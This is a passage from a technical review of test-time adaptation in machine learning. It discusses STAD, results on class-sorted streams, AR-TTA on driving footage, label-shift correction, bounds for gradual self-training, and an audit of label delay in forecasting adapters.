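Schirmer and colleagues used $\kappa_{\text{trans}} = 1000$ and $\kappa_{\text{ems}} = 100$ in several tests. With these values, suppose the images of a class have drifted 20 degrees from its old prototype. If the batch contains one such image, the old position has ten times the weight of that image, and the prototype turns by about 2 degrees. Ten images together have the same weight as the old position, so the prototype turns by 10 degrees. With 64 images, it turns by 17. This limits the damage a small batch can do, while still letting a large batch move the prototype most of the way.

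A second version uses Gaussian distributions and multiplies each old prototype by a learned matrix, so it can follow a steady trend. The standard version has no such term and only limits how fast prototypes move. Because the size of each matrix grows with the square of the number of features, the researchers ran the Gaussian version only on Yearbook, where the network produces 32 features per image, compared with 1,024 on FMoW-Time.

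STAD gained 4.2 points on Yearbook and its Gaussian version gained 4.9, with improvements of about 10 points in some years of the 1980s. These gains are useful, but the frozen model's accuracy had fallen nearly 17 points from its in-period level of about 98%, so the two versions recovered between a quarter and three-tenths of the loss. On EVIS and FMoW-Time, STAD was within a tenth of a point of the frozen model. The evidence for adapting only the last layer is therefore mainly that it did less harm. The worst loss among methods that did this was 2.2 points, compared with 10.9 among methods that changed the normalisation layers.

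STAD cannot detect concept drift. *Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (2024), the first version of the paper, says the method works only if any such drift is modest.

### What the ablation tests

To find out whether the link to earlier prototypes matters, Schirmer and colleagues removed it and fitted the clusters to each batch separately.

| Data | Frozen | STAD | STAD without the link |
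|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 81.30 | 85.50 | 61.03 |
| FMoW-Time, sorted by class | 68.94 | 86.25 | 68.87 |
| CIFAR-10-C, gradual | 73.46 | 76.99 | 73.57 |

Without the link, the gains disappeared, and on Yearbook accuracy fell 20 points below the frozen model's. The researchers conclude that modelling how the data shift over time is crucial.

The result is firmer evidence that the link helps than that it helps by following change over time. Removing the link takes away the memory of where each class was last year, but it also disconnects the prototypes from the source model's class vectors, which came from labelled training data. Clusters fitted to unlabelled images alone can easily end up under the wrong class. Pulling each prototype back towards its original position, instead of its latest one, would show how much of the benefit comes from following change.

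Yearbook accuracy stayed at 85.50% for values of $\kappa_{\text{trans}}$ from 50 to 5,000. This does not resolve the question either, because on that data set they were only starting values, which STAD then re-estimated. On the other data sets, $\kappa_{\text{trans}}$ stayed fixed.

*BayesTTA* (2025) also models gradual change, in this case for CLIP. It shows that existing methods fall short on CIFAR-10 photographs with smoothly altered lighting. Such changes are more like those in the corruption tests than like new designs of car or phone.

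### Images sorted by class

Schirmer and colleagues consider evenly shuffled classes unlikely in practice and repeated the tests with the images sorted by class and the classes in random order. They retuned every method for this setting. Sorting cannot affect the frozen model. The last column covers the new photographs of ImageNetV2.

| Method | Yearbook | EVIS | FMoW-Time | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
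| Frozen | 81.30 | 56.59 | 68.94 | 63.18 |
| Batch statistics alone | 70.47 | 14.48 | 10.14 | 43.20 |
| Tent | 70.47 | 14.49 | 10.21 | 43.20 |
| LAME | 82.70 | 69.37 | 83.05 | 80.47 |
| T3A | 83.46 | 57.32 | 66.83 | 63.47 |
| STAD | 84.46 | 62.08 | 86.25 | 81.46 |

Tent's score on FMoW-Time fell from 67.86% to 10.21%, and again using batch statistics alone did about as badly. When a batch of 64 satellite images shows only airports, subtracting the batch mean removes what the airports have in common. CoTTA, SHOT and SAR failed in the same way, scoring between 10.08% and 10.27%.

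STAD benefits from the same batch. Suppose one picture's features favour "race track" over "airport" by 55 to 45, but STAD has estimated that 90% of the batch are airports and 2% are race tracks. Its assignment formula then gives "airport" a probability of about 97%. The airport prototype moves towards the picture, which may change the final prediction. LAME has a similar advantage, because nearly all of an image's neighbours belong to its own class.

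STAD's 17-point gain on FMoW-Time therefore came mostly from the order of the images, since it gained nothing when the same images were shuffled. LAME, which kept every weight fixed and had no memory of earlier batches, reached 83.05%, a gain about four-fifths as large as STAD's. On EVIS, it beat STAD by 7 points. The clearest evidence that order matters is from ImageNetV2, whose images do not form a sequence over the years. Sorting them still raised STAD's accuracy from 62.39%, slightly below the frozen model's, to 81.46%.

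The size of these effects in deployment depends on how long the runs of a single class are. If the pictures in EVIS are evenly spread, sorting them by class within each year would produce runs of about 480 pictures, or nearly five full batches. Few streams deliver all of a year's airports and then all of its hospitals, although a survey aircraft may photograph farmland for an hour. Real data probably lie between the conditions in the two tables. Even a moderate class imbalance could seriously reduce accuracy for methods that use batch statistics, while LAME and STAD should benefit less as the classes mix.

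Others have found the same weakness with less extreme orderings. In *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation*, Jang and Chung (2024) report large losses for existing methods when class frequencies change along with the images. These methods then confuse classes in similar ways across different kinds of image shift, and Jang and Chung use these patterns to correct the predictions. In *Logit-Adjusted Test-Time Adaptation under Partial Class Imbalance*, Weerasinghe, Tennakoon and colleagues (2026) find that entropy-based methods get worse over long streams in which some classes never appear, because updates to batch normalisation bias the features. In *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction*, Marsden, Döbler and Yang (2024) argue that a method for use after deployment should cope with both shuffled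 and correlated streams, whether or not conditions keep changing.

### Batch size and training runs

Schirmer and colleagues also varied the batch size from 1 to 2,048. The table gives accuracies on the shuffled streams for a batch size of 1, where each image arrives alone.

| Method | Yearbook | EVIS | FMoW-Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 81.30 | 56.59 | 68.94 |
| Batch statistics alone | 73.32 | 11.12 | 3.46 |
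| Tent | 61.33 | 10.80 | 4.00 |
| CoTTA | 55.91 | 10.04 | 3.42 |
| LAME | 81.29 | 56.59 | 68.94 |
| T3A | 83.51 | 57.63 | 66.78 |
| STAD | 84.32 | 56.15 | 68.88 |

Tent was close to chance on EVIS and FMoW-Time. On Yearbook, the entropy step did lower accuracy further in this setting, and Tent scored 12 points less than batch statistics alone. T3A's accuracy was practically the same as with large batches, because the method accumulates examples over the whole stream.

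On the sorted FMoW-Time stream, STAD scored 71.22% with single images and 86.25% with batches of 64, so most of its gain there required a group of images from the same class. STAD did best on the sorted EVIS and FMoW-Time streams with batches of around 16, a size that a developer would have had to know in advance. STAD is also slow on large feature spaces. On FMoW-Time, it took 31 times as long as the frozen model in unoptimised code, while T3A took less than twice as long.

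On Yearbook, the frozen model's accuracy varied between training runs by about as much as STAD improved it. The ± figure over three runs was 4.18 points before adaptation and 1.34 points after. Each adapted model started from one of the same three networks, so the narrower spread means the weaker networks gained more than the stronger ones. A developer with a good network can therefore expect less than the average gain. On FMoW-Time, the frozen model varied by only 0.20 points, so the losses of a point or more from Tent and batch statistics are less likely to be due to chance.

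### Driving video

Video is a naturally ordered stream in which consecutive frames tend to show the same things. In *AR-TTA*, Sójka, Cygert and colleagues (2023) tested adaptation on CLAD-C, a set of real driving images with changes in weather, light and traffic. They trained the source model on the first recording and tested it on five later ones, two by day and three by night. They also used SHIFT-C, a set of simulated driving scenes, with a source model trained on clear daytime weather. These changes happen over hours and days instead of years.

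| Method | Real, day | Real, night | Real, all | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 86.2 | 73.1 | 81.7 | 93.4 |
| Batch statistics alone | 71.1 | 69.6 | 70.6 | 86.0 |
| Tent | 71.4 | 70.3 | 71.1 | 82.7 |
| EATA | 71.2 | 69.6 | 70.6 | 86.1 |
| CoTTA | 71.1 | 73.2 | 71.8 | 78.6 |
| SAR | 71.2 | 69.6 | 70.6 | 86.0 |
| AR-TTA | 86.4 | 75.3 | 82.6 | 93.7 |

On the real footage, all the existing methods did worse overall than the frozen model, although each had beaten it by at least about 19 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images in the same study. Most of the loss was on daytime footage, where the frozen model was already accurate. At night, CoTTA matched the frozen model on average and beat it on one of the three recordings.

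AR-TTA, the group's own method, has a student and a slowly changing teacher, like CoTTA. It differs in how it treats the normalisation statistics. Instead of discarding the stored values $\phi_S$, it mixes them with those of the current batch, $\phi_T$:

$$\phi = (1-\beta)\,\phi_S + \beta\,\phi_T.$$

The weight $\beta$ stays close to zero when the batch resembles earlier data and rises with the distance between the two sets of statistics. AR-TTA also stores some labelled training images and blends them with the test images during updates, so that the network continues to train on correct labels.

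When these parts were added one at a time, learning from a moving teacher scored 70.6% on the real footage, and mixing the statistics raised this to 82.2%. The stored training images and the blending together added only another 0.4 points. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, by contrast, mixing the statistics added 0.4 points, and the training images with blending added 3.1. Nearly all of AR-TTA's advantage over the other methods on real footage therefore came from mixing the statistics, which kept more of what the frozen model already had.

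AR-TTA beat the frozen model by 0.9 points on the real images and 0.3 on the simulated ones. When every class counted equally, AR-TTA no longer had an advantage on the real images, scoring 54.0% to the frozen model's 54.1%.

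## What unlabelled data can reveal about a shift

Suppose a spam filter starts to receive invoices from a new billing service, which soon make up 10% of its messages. The invoices could all be genuine, or they could all be fraudulent copies with exactly the same text. Without labels, the filter receives the same data in both cases, so it must treat the invoices the same way. Whether it blocks an invoice or lets it through, that decision is wrong in one of the two cases. Its errors on the invoices therefore add up to 10% of all messages across the two cases, so in at least one of them it misclassifies at least 5% of all messages.

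This limit applies to a frozen filter as well as to every method that adapts without labels, so it isn't a reason to prefer freezing. Adaptation can be reliable only under an assumption that rules out one of the futures.

### Assumptions that are not enough

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined which assumptions would be enough. Their learner receives labelled examples from the training period and unlabelled examples from a later one. It succeeds if its later error is, with high probability, close to that of the best classifier in a given family, such as all thresholds on one measurement. They considered three assumptions:

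- The inputs look similar in the two periods. The distance between them is $d = 2\sup_A |Q(A) - P(A)|$, where $Q(A)$ and $P(A)$ are the shares of earlier and later inputs in a region $A$, and the regions are those on which two classifiers in the family disagree.
- A single classifier in the family has a low error in both periods.
- The shift is a pure covariate shift.

They proved that no method is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift and only one of the other two assumptions. A simplified version of one of their examples uses a measurement from 0 to 99. The training data contain only odd values, all labelled negative, and the later data contain only even values, all labelled positive. Covariate shift holds because no value changes its label, and any threshold splits the two sets of inputs in almost the same proportions. Yet a threshold that fits the training data gets nearly every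 later case wrong.

Real labels rarely alternate like this, but the example matters in practice because almost no photograph or patient record occurs twice. Knowing only that a shift is a covariate shift therefore reveals very little about the labels of new inputs.

The first two assumptions together do give a guarantee. Leaving out sampling error, *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives it as

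$$\text{later error} \le \text{earlier error} + \tfrac{1}{2}d + \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the smallest total error, summed over both periods, that one classifier can achieve. Unlabelled data can be used to estimate $d$ but not $\lambda$, which depends on the later labels. The guarantee also covers a classifier that never changes. Indeed, Ben-David and colleagues observed that most, if not all, of the guarantees known in 2010 were for methods that ignored the later inputs.

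One obvious way to use those inputs is to give more weight to training examples that resemble them. The same paper describes pairs of tasks with indistinguishable data where this weighting greatly helps on one task and does great harm on the other. Unlabelled data can still be valuable under stronger assumptions. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner describe settings where a large unlabelled sample brings the number of labelled examples needed back down to the usual level, but the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the range of possible inputs grows.

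### Recovering the class frequencies under label shift

Label shift is a much more useful assumption because it means each class still looks the same. A frozen classifier therefore keeps the same error rate on each class, and those rates can be used to work out the new class frequencies.

Take a classifier trained on two equally common classes that is right 90% of the time on each. If a share $q$ of later cases is positive, the share of positive predictions is

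$$0.90q + 0.10(1-q) = 0.10 + 0.80q.$$

If 74% of predictions are positive, then $q = (0.74 - 0.10)/0.80 = 80\%$. Counting the positive predictions would give an estimate six points too low.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extends this to any number of classes. Let $C_{ij}$ be the share of class $j$ that the classifier labels as $i$, measured on held-out data from the training period. In the new data, the shares of predictions $\mu$ and of true classes $q$ then satisfy $\mu = Cq$, so $q = C^{-1}\mu$. This requires $C$ to be invertible and the training data to include every class that appears later, but the classifier can be inaccurate or badly calibrated.

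A weak classifier makes the estimate much noisier. With 100 later predictions, the estimate of 80% has a standard error of about 5.5 points. For a classifier that is right 60% of the time on each class, the divisor is 0.20 instead of 0.80, so the standard error rises to about 25 points. At 50% accuracy, the predictions carry no information about $q$.

Once the new frequencies are known, Bayes' rule corrects each prediction:

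$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{\dfrac{q(y)}{p(y)}\,p(y \mid x)}{\sum_j \dfrac{q(j)}{p(j)}\,p(j \mid x)},$$

where $p$ refers to the training period and $q$ to the later one. A prediction of 60% made under equal classes has odds of 1.5 to 1. Positives are now four times as common as negatives, so the odds become 6 to 1, or about 86%. A score of 20% becomes 50%, so any case above 20% now counts as positive.

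The correction does not change the network's weights. Without it, the classifier in this example is still right 90% of the time, because it is equally accurate on both classes. But its probabilities are based on the old class frequencies, and using the new ones could make it more accurate.

*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) estimates the frequencies with an older method, expectation maximisation (EM). EM starts from the training frequencies, corrects every prediction, averages the corrected probabilities to get new frequencies, and repeats. If the classifier in the example gives every positive prediction a probability of 90% and every negative one 10%, the first three estimates are 69%, 76% and 78%, and later ones approach 80%.

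EM assumes calibrated probabilities, but neural networks often produce uncalibrated ones. Alexandari and colleagues therefore recalibrated the outputs on held-out data before applying EM, with a separate adjustment for each class. EM with this recalibration did better than methods based on the matrix $C$ on handwritten digits, small photographs and retinal images. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still describes it as the best performer in practice. It adds that the classifier must also be reasonably accurate on the new data, a condition that papers after the original seldom mention.

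Rescaling cannot change a probability of zero, however. Some systems first narrow the options to a set of candidate labels. If that set omits the true label, no correction for class frequencies can recover it, as *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) points out.

### If the classes also look different

Label shift is only one possible explanation for 74% positive predictions. The table gives three.

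| True share of positives | Positives that the classifier detects | Negatives that it calls positive | Positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 10% | 74% |
| 91% | 80% | 10% | 74% |
| 50% | 90% | 58% | 74% |

Only the first row is pure label shift. In the second, positives have become harder to recognise. In the third, the class frequencies have not changed, but many negatives now look like positives.

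The matrix method would estimate 80% in every row. In the third row, only 61% of the cases predicted positive are really positive. The frozen model already gives these cases a 90% probability of being positive, and the method's correction would raise that to 97%.

Lipton and colleagues suggest checking the label shift assumption by reweighting the training examples to match the estimated class frequencies, then comparing their features with those of the later inputs. Under label shift, the two should match apart from sampling error. A mismatch is evidence against the assumption, but a match doesn't prove it, because the labels could have changed while the inputs stayed the same. They also warn that correcting for a nonexistent shift can damage a classifier, so they propose correcting only after a test finds a likely change.

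Other work relaxes the assumption. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) lets class frequencies change differently for different groups. For example, a disease might become more common only among older patients, as long as the distribution of the other data in the record stays the same for patients of a given age and disease status. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) extends EM to a type of shift that combines covariate and label shift. These models fit more situations but still rely on assumptions about the labels that unlabelled data cannot fully confirm.

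### Following a gradual shift in small steps

Adaptation can also work when the classes themselves move, provided they move slowly enough. For example, a measurement might start at −1 for negatives and 1 for positives, with a threshold at 0, and both values might rise by 0.6 a year. After one year they are −0.4 and 1.6, so the old threshold still separates them, and the model can move its threshold to 0.6, halfway between the groups. The new threshold still works after the second year, when the values are 0.2 and 2.2. A model that skipped the first year's update would still have its threshold at 0, so it would begin adapting to the second year's data with every negative labelled positive.

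This procedure is called gradual self-training. At each step, the current model labels the new examples, and a new model trains on those labels. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved an error bound for linear classifiers with two classes under these conditions:

- At every step, some classifier separates most examples by at least a margin $\gamma$. It can be a different classifier each time.
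- Each class moves by less than the margin. More precisely, it is possible to turn one step's distribution of the class into the next without moving any point further than $\rho$, where $\rho < \gamma$.
- The class frequencies stay the same.
- The inputs are not too large on average.

Let $L$ be a loss between 0 and 1 that is never smaller than the error rate. After one step,

$$L_{\text{new}} \le \frac{2}{1-\rho/\gamma}\,L_{\text{old}} + \alpha^* + O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right),$$

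where $\alpha^*$ is the lowest loss that any classifier in the family can achieve on the new data, and $n$ is the number of unlabelled examples. If the classes move by half the margin at each step, the multiplier is 4. With $\alpha^*$ and the starting loss both at 1% and unlimited data, the bound is 5% after one step, 21% after two and 85% after three. Over $T$ steps the bound has the form $e^{cT}(\alpha_0 + O(1/\sqrt n))$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\alpha_0$ is the starting loss and $c$ is a constant.

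Errors accumulate because wrong labels from one model become training data for the next. Kumar and colleagues constructed a case in which the loss roughly doubles every two steps even with unlimited unlabelled data, so the exponential growth in their error bound is not just the result of a loose proof. They also showed that self-training can double a model's loss when the data have not changed, whereas a frozen model would have kept its original loss.

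Self-training also needs regularisation to change the model, even with unlimited data. In the example, the old threshold of 0 agrees with all its own labels after the first year, so fitting them does not require moving it. Regularisation here favours a threshold far from both groups. The model must also train on definite labels instead of its own probabilities, which it already fits perfectly.

On school portraits, gradual self-training reached 84% accuracy, compared with 77% for adapting directly to the latest pictures and 75% for the frozen model.

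A slow change over time may not count as a small step in the theorem's sense. When Kumar and colleagues rotated handwritten digits a little further at each step, gradual self-training reached 88% accuracy. When they kept the same start and end points but gradually mixed in more fully rotated digits, accuracy was 34%, about the same as for adapting directly to the end point. New product designs may resemble the second case, because a new phone can look very different from older ones as soon as it is released, while its share of the pictures grows slowly.

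The theorem also excludes label shift, and the label-shift corrections only apply if each class keeps looking the same. If both the class frequencies and the appearance of the classes change in a stream, neither set of conditions is met.

### Better bounds and stronger assumptions

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the exponential bound with

$$\varepsilon_T \le \varepsilon_0 + O\!\left(T\Delta + \frac{T}{\sqrt n}\right) + \tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}\right),$$

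where $\varepsilon_0$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are the first and last errors and $\Delta$ is the average distance between one step's joint distribution of inputs and labels and the next. $T\Delta$ is therefore the total distance travelled, and $T/\sqrt n$ is the sampling error that builds up along the way. Dividing a change into more steps makes each one smaller but adds sampling error, so the best number lies in between. On four data sets, including school portraits, the final error first fell and then rose as the number of steps increased.

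This bound doesn't show that self-training beats a frozen model. The paper's first lemma bounds the change in any fixed classifier's error by a constant times the distance between the two distributions, so a frozen model has a bound of $\varepsilon_0 + O(T\Delta)$, without the sampling terms. $\Delta$ depends on the labels, so unlabelled data cannot be used to measure it. Kumar and colleagues' bound grows much faster, but their paper includes cases in which the frozen model gets everything wrong and self-training gets everything right.

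Under stronger assumptions about the data, errors need not accumulate. Kumar and colleagues also studied classes that form round Gaussian clouds and move slowly. With a good enough starting classifier and unlimited unlabelled data, the classifier that minimises the self-training loss at each step is the best possible one, so earlier errors disappear. They did not prove that the training procedure reaches that minimum. *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Manifold-Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves that its method eliminates error propagation for a mixture of two Gaussians and for a broader class of "expandable" distributions. Images collected over many years may not satisfy such conditions.

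### A study of supervision drift

In some applications, the labels are indirect measurements. Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026) call a change in how such labels relate to the inputs "supervision drift" in *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*. They studied human cells containing Cas13d, a protein that targets RNA. Each example was one of about 252,000 RNA transcripts, and the inputs were its abundance and its percentile rank within the sample. The label was a response score, calculated once from the difference between day 7 and day 2 in one cell line and reused in every test.

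The models were trained on day-2 inputs and then frozen. The table gives the results for ridge regression, a linear model. An $R^2$ below zero means the model's squared errors were larger than those from always predicting the average label. No test transcript contributed to its own recomputed label.

| Test | $R^2$ | Rank correlation | $R^2$, recomputed labels | Rank correlation, recomputed labels |
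|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cell line, day 2 | 0.356 | 0.442 | 0.051 | 0.205 |
| From another cell line, day 2 | 0.331 | 0.399 | −0.227 | −0.205 |
| From day 2 to day 7 | −0.145 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.064 |

With the original labels, the model worked across cell lines but failed over time, and two more flexible models showed the same pattern. The correlation between a transcript's abundance and its label went from −0.468 on day 2 to −0.001 on day 7. Shoeibi and colleagues conclude that the model failed more because the relationship between inputs and labels changed than because the inputs alone changed. Models that used only percentile ranks also failed on day 7, which supports this conclusion to some extent, because the ranks have the same distribution in every sample, apart from ties. For the same reason, unlabelled ranks would have given little warning of the failure.

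However, the way the labels were made could explain much of the result. The score subtracts the day-2 level, so a measurement that happens to be high on day 2 lowers the score. This alone could create a negative correlation on day 2 that disappears on day 7. The type of RNA sequencing also differed between the two days, so the measurement method changed along with the time. With the recomputed labels, ridge regression did worse across cell lines than over time, which contradicts the original contrast. The study gives no uncertainty intervals for these figures.

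The researchers tried two simple remedies, neither of which could have been expected to help. One added an indicator of the experimental context, which was constant during training because all the training data came from one context. The other standardised the inputs using training statistics, which rescales both days identically and so leaves any mismatch between them. They did not test any method that adapts to the day-7 inputs.

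## Forecasting when the true values arrive late

Forecasting adapters can learn from matured labels, the true values for past forecasts, only after those values arrive. If a model issues a 24-hour forecast of electricity demand at noon on Monday, nobody can score all of it before noon on Tuesday.

Suppose that in an evaluation, the adapter receives all 24 true values at 1 p.m. on Monday, one hour after the noon forecast. The next forecast covers 2 p.m. on Monday to 1 p.m. on Tuesday, and the adapter has just trained on 23 of those 24 hours. If a cold spell pushes demand above the noon forecast from 8 p.m. onward, the adapter trains on the higher values seven hours before they occur and raises its evening forecast. A working system could not do this because it would not yet have the evening's true values.

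Fentazi and colleagues made the delay a variable, $d$, in their tests. An adapter can use the label of a forecast issued at step $s$ only from step $s+d$. For a horizon of $H$ steps, $d=H$ is the shortest delay that avoids leakage, and $d=1$ is the leaky setting in the example. Delays longer than $H$ represent cases where meters report late or someone has to check the readings first.

One of their simplest correctors adds a running average of recent errors to each forecast. On ETTh2, a set of hourly readings from an electricity transformer, its mean squared error was 0.63 with $d=1$ and 1.32 with $d=24$. Repeating the last observed value gives an error of 1.12, so the leak made the corrector look better than this baseline when it is actually worse.

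Part of a label arrives before the rest. If a model issues a four-day hourly forecast at noon on Monday, the true values for the first day are known by noon on Tuesday, and an adapter can legitimately train on those 24 values. TAFAS, which introduced this kind of adaptation to forecasting, then replaces the remaining three days of the Monday forecast, and the reported score includes the replacement. The frozen baseline's forecast is not revised, although the baseline could also issue a new forecast on Tuesday with those values among its inputs.

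Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting*, tested whether the new values are more useful for training or as inputs. They compared the revised early forecast with the forecast the same system made from the latest inputs, before training on the new values. The revised forecast was generally less accurate over the hours that both covered. They recommend training only on matured labels, and treat a batch of forecasts as matured only when all the true values for its last forecast have arrived.

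### What the adapters change

Most forecasting adapters correct one channel at a time, a channel being a single series such as one transformer reading. In its basic form, the correction is

$$x' = x + \tanh(g)\,(Wx + b),$$

where $x$ is either the input window or the forecast, and the adapter learns the matrix $W$, the offsets $b$ and the gate $g$ during use. With $g=0$, the signal passes through unchanged.

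- **TAFAS** places such a module before the forecaster and another after it. It trains both on partly observed and matured labels, in batches about as long as the main cycle in the data.
- **PETSA** keeps this layout but builds each large matrix from two thin ones, which cuts the number of parameters. Its gate depends on the input, and its loss also compares the frequencies in the forecast with those in the true values.
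- **COSA** corrects only the forecast. Its single module also receives a short summary of recent true values, and by default it takes 20 gradient steps at each update.
- **DynaTTA** corrects the input, and makes its updates stronger or weaker according to how far recent data seem to have shifted.

Two newer designs, PETSA and FAC, use fewer parameters than TAFAS. FAC, by Wang and colleagues, converts the input and the forecast into frequencies, then rescales and shifts each frequency separately. For seven channels and a 96-step horizon, FAC has 2,758 parameters, PETSA has 25,934, and the standard TAFAS has 130,382.

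The other method is *DBCM*, by Jeon, Kang and colleagues (2026), who found that forecast errors tend to move together across channels. On average, 30% of the possible directions of variation accounted for 93% of the variance. DBCM therefore learns one correction shared by all channels and adds a small separate correction for each.

The papers disagree about whether COSA's own evaluation leaks future data. Fentazi and colleagues say it does not. Jeon and colleagues say that COSA scores a batch and then trains on all the batch's true values, including some that have not yet arrived. Wang and colleagues show that when the horizon is long compared with the batch, those values can overlap with the ones the next forecasts must predict.

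### The delay audit

Fentazi and colleagues modified the released code of TAFAS, PETSA, COSA and DynaTTA to enforce the delay. The forecaster was PatchTST, a transformer that reads a series in short segments. They trained it on the first 25% of each series with the recipe from COSA's code release, used 5% for validation and tested on the remaining 70%. The 24-step forecasts covered 24 hours for hourly data but six hours for ETTm1, whose readings come every 15 minutes.

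The significance test calculated the difference in error between two methods at every step, then resampled these differences in two-day blocks so that a run of similar errors would not count as many independent observations. The difference between two methods was considered significant if its 95% interval excluded zero.

The table gives mean squared errors, in standardised units, at the shortest delay that avoids leakage. Lower errors are better. The last two rows show simple correctors, which the next part explains.

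| Method | ETTm1 | ETTh2 | Weather | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 1.801 | 1.120 | 1.043 | 71.836 | 2.574 |
| Repeat the value from a day earlier | 0.963 | 1.484 | 1.768 | 6.456 | 0.783 |
| Frozen PatchTST | 1.524 | 1.373 | 0.655 | 4.755 | 0.413 |
| TAFAS | 1.403 | 1.386 | 0.656 | 4.807 | 0.412 |
| PETSA | 1.502 | 1.441 | 0.787 | 6.622 | 0.460 |
| COSA | 1.024 | 1.734 | 0.648 | 5.525 | 0.412 |
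| DynaTTA | 0.617 | 1.488 | 0.697 | 5.456 | not run |
| RLS bank | 0.661 | 1.508 | 0.624 | 4.758 | 0.410 |
| ELF mix | 0.562 | 1.065 | 0.610 | not run | not run |

All four adapters lowered the average error on ETTm1. DynaTTA cut it by 60%, while PETSA's small gain was significant in only one of three training runs. The frozen forecaster was a weak baseline, because repeating the previous day's values gave a lower error than both the frozen forecaster and three of the four adapted versions. It evidently handled the daily cycle badly, which left the adapters a lot to correct.

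On the other four data sets, the largest significant gain from any of the four adapters was 0.5%, for TAFAS on Traffic. That gain became a small but significant loss when the labels arrived another 24 steps late. On Electricity, all four adapters were significantly worse than the frozen model, by amounts ranging from 1% for TAFAS to 39% for PETSA. On Weather, PETSA was significantly worse by 20% and DynaTTA by 6%.

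Longer delays reduced accuracy most on ETTh2. When labels arrived 96 steps after the forecast, COSA's error rose to 2.13, 55% above the frozen model's. On ETTm1, however, COSA's error fell from 1.02 to 0.90 when the delay went from 24 to 48 steps. The longer delay prevented COSA from training on partly observed forecasts, and Fentazi and colleagues conclude that those early updates had been making its forecasts worse.

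At the shortest delay, the audit's changes did not alter how the released code behaved, so any leak remaining in COSA's code would have made COSA look better than it is.

COSA's results also depended on its settings, and neither configuration in the release was a good choice for both ETTh2 and ETTm1. The second configuration has a lower learning rate than the default and takes three gradient steps per update instead of 20. In the one training run tested on ETTh2, it made COSA's error almost identical to the frozen model's, at 1.2353 against 1.2355 for the longest delay. With the default settings, COSA's error was 1.995. On ETTm1, the second configuration was significantly worse than the default.

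### Correctors without gradient steps

The RLS bank is Fentazi and colleagues' own method, built on recursive least squares, a standard technique from signal processing. For each channel and each step of the horizon, it corrects the frozen forecast $\hat y$ as

$$\tilde y = w_1\hat y + w_2 + w_3\,(y_{\text{last}} - \bar y) + w_4\,(y_{\text{day}} - \bar y),$$

where $y_{\text{last}}$ is the latest observation, $y_{\text{day}}$ is the value from the same time a day earlier, and $\bar y$ is the average over the past day. The weights start at $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, so the first output is the frozen forecast.

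When a label $y$ matures, the method updates the weights. Write $x$ for the four inputs to the correction, including the constant 1. Then

$$k = \frac{Px}{\lambda + x^\top P x}, \qquad w \leftarrow w + k\,(y - w^\top x), \qquad P \leftarrow \frac{1}{\lambda}\,(P - k\,x^\top P).$$

The matrix $P$ records how uncertain the weights still are, and $k$ sets how far each weight moves. When the forgetting factor $\lambda$ is below 1, old errors count for less. With $\lambda = 0.99$ the memory is about 100 steps, and with $\lambda = 1$ all past errors count equally.

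If the only weight is the constant $w_2$, with $P=1$ and $\lambda = 0.99$, the first label moves $w_2$ by half of the observed error. The second moves it by a third of the remaining error, and after many labels each new one moves it by 1% of the error, without anyone having to choose a learning rate. Fentazi and colleagues also limit $P$, because otherwise the filters could become highly unstable on data sets with hundreds of channels.

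The best forgetting factor differs between series, so the bank runs six filters with different factors, adds the frozen forecast as a seventh option and outputs the median. Following whichever filter has recently done best is riskier, because with delayed labels the system would keep following a filter for up to $d$ steps after it had begun to fail. In a test with another forecaster, the linear model DLinear, following the best recent filter gave an error of 10.5 on Weather, compared with 0.80 for the median. The exception was Electricity, where the fastest-forgetting filter was best throughout and following it beat the median by 10%.

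The second corrector is a version of a published method called ELF. It fits a new linear forecaster to the incoming data, using the latest 96 values of each channel to predict each future step. It then mixes this forecaster's predictions with the frozen model's, giving more weight to whichever has had the smaller recent error.

On ETTm1, the ELF mix was significantly better than all four adapters at every delay. The RLS bank beat all of them except DynaTTA, which was 7% better than the bank at the shortest delay and statistically tied with it at longer ones. Each DynaTTA update took about 2,500 times as long as an update of the bank.

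The new linear forecaster, fitted to recent data, did even better alone, with an error of 0.515 on ETTm1. So the best result on the one data set where adaptation clearly worked did not use the frozen network.

Both correctors have weaknesses. On ETTh2 with the longest delay, the RLS bank was 27% worse than the frozen model, because its six adapting filters together outweigh the single frozen forecast even when the frozen forecast is best. The ELF mix avoided this by returning most of the weight to the frozen model. But its computational demands grow quickly with the length of the input window, so Fentazi and colleagues did not run it on Electricity or Traffic. On ETTh2, even the ELF mix was not significantly better than repeating the last value.

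The 25-fold difference in frozen error between training recipes, mentioned earlier, came from Electricity. Frozen PatchTST had an error of 119.6 with Fentazi and colleagues' own recipe and 4.76 with the one used for the table. The RLS bank cut the 119.6 by 95%, to 5.71, which was still worse than the better-trained network without correction. It did not improve the better-trained network. On ETTm1, their own recipe gave the lower frozen error, 1.14 compared with 1.52.

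### Why other papers report gains

Jeon and colleagues tested DBCM in 144 settings, combining six forecasters, six data sets and four horizons. On average, it lowered the frozen model's error by 6.2%, compared with 4.1% for TAFAS and 2.6% for PETSA. On the Electricity data set with the iTransformer forecaster, DBCM lowered the average error by 4.6% and TAFAS by 3.2%.

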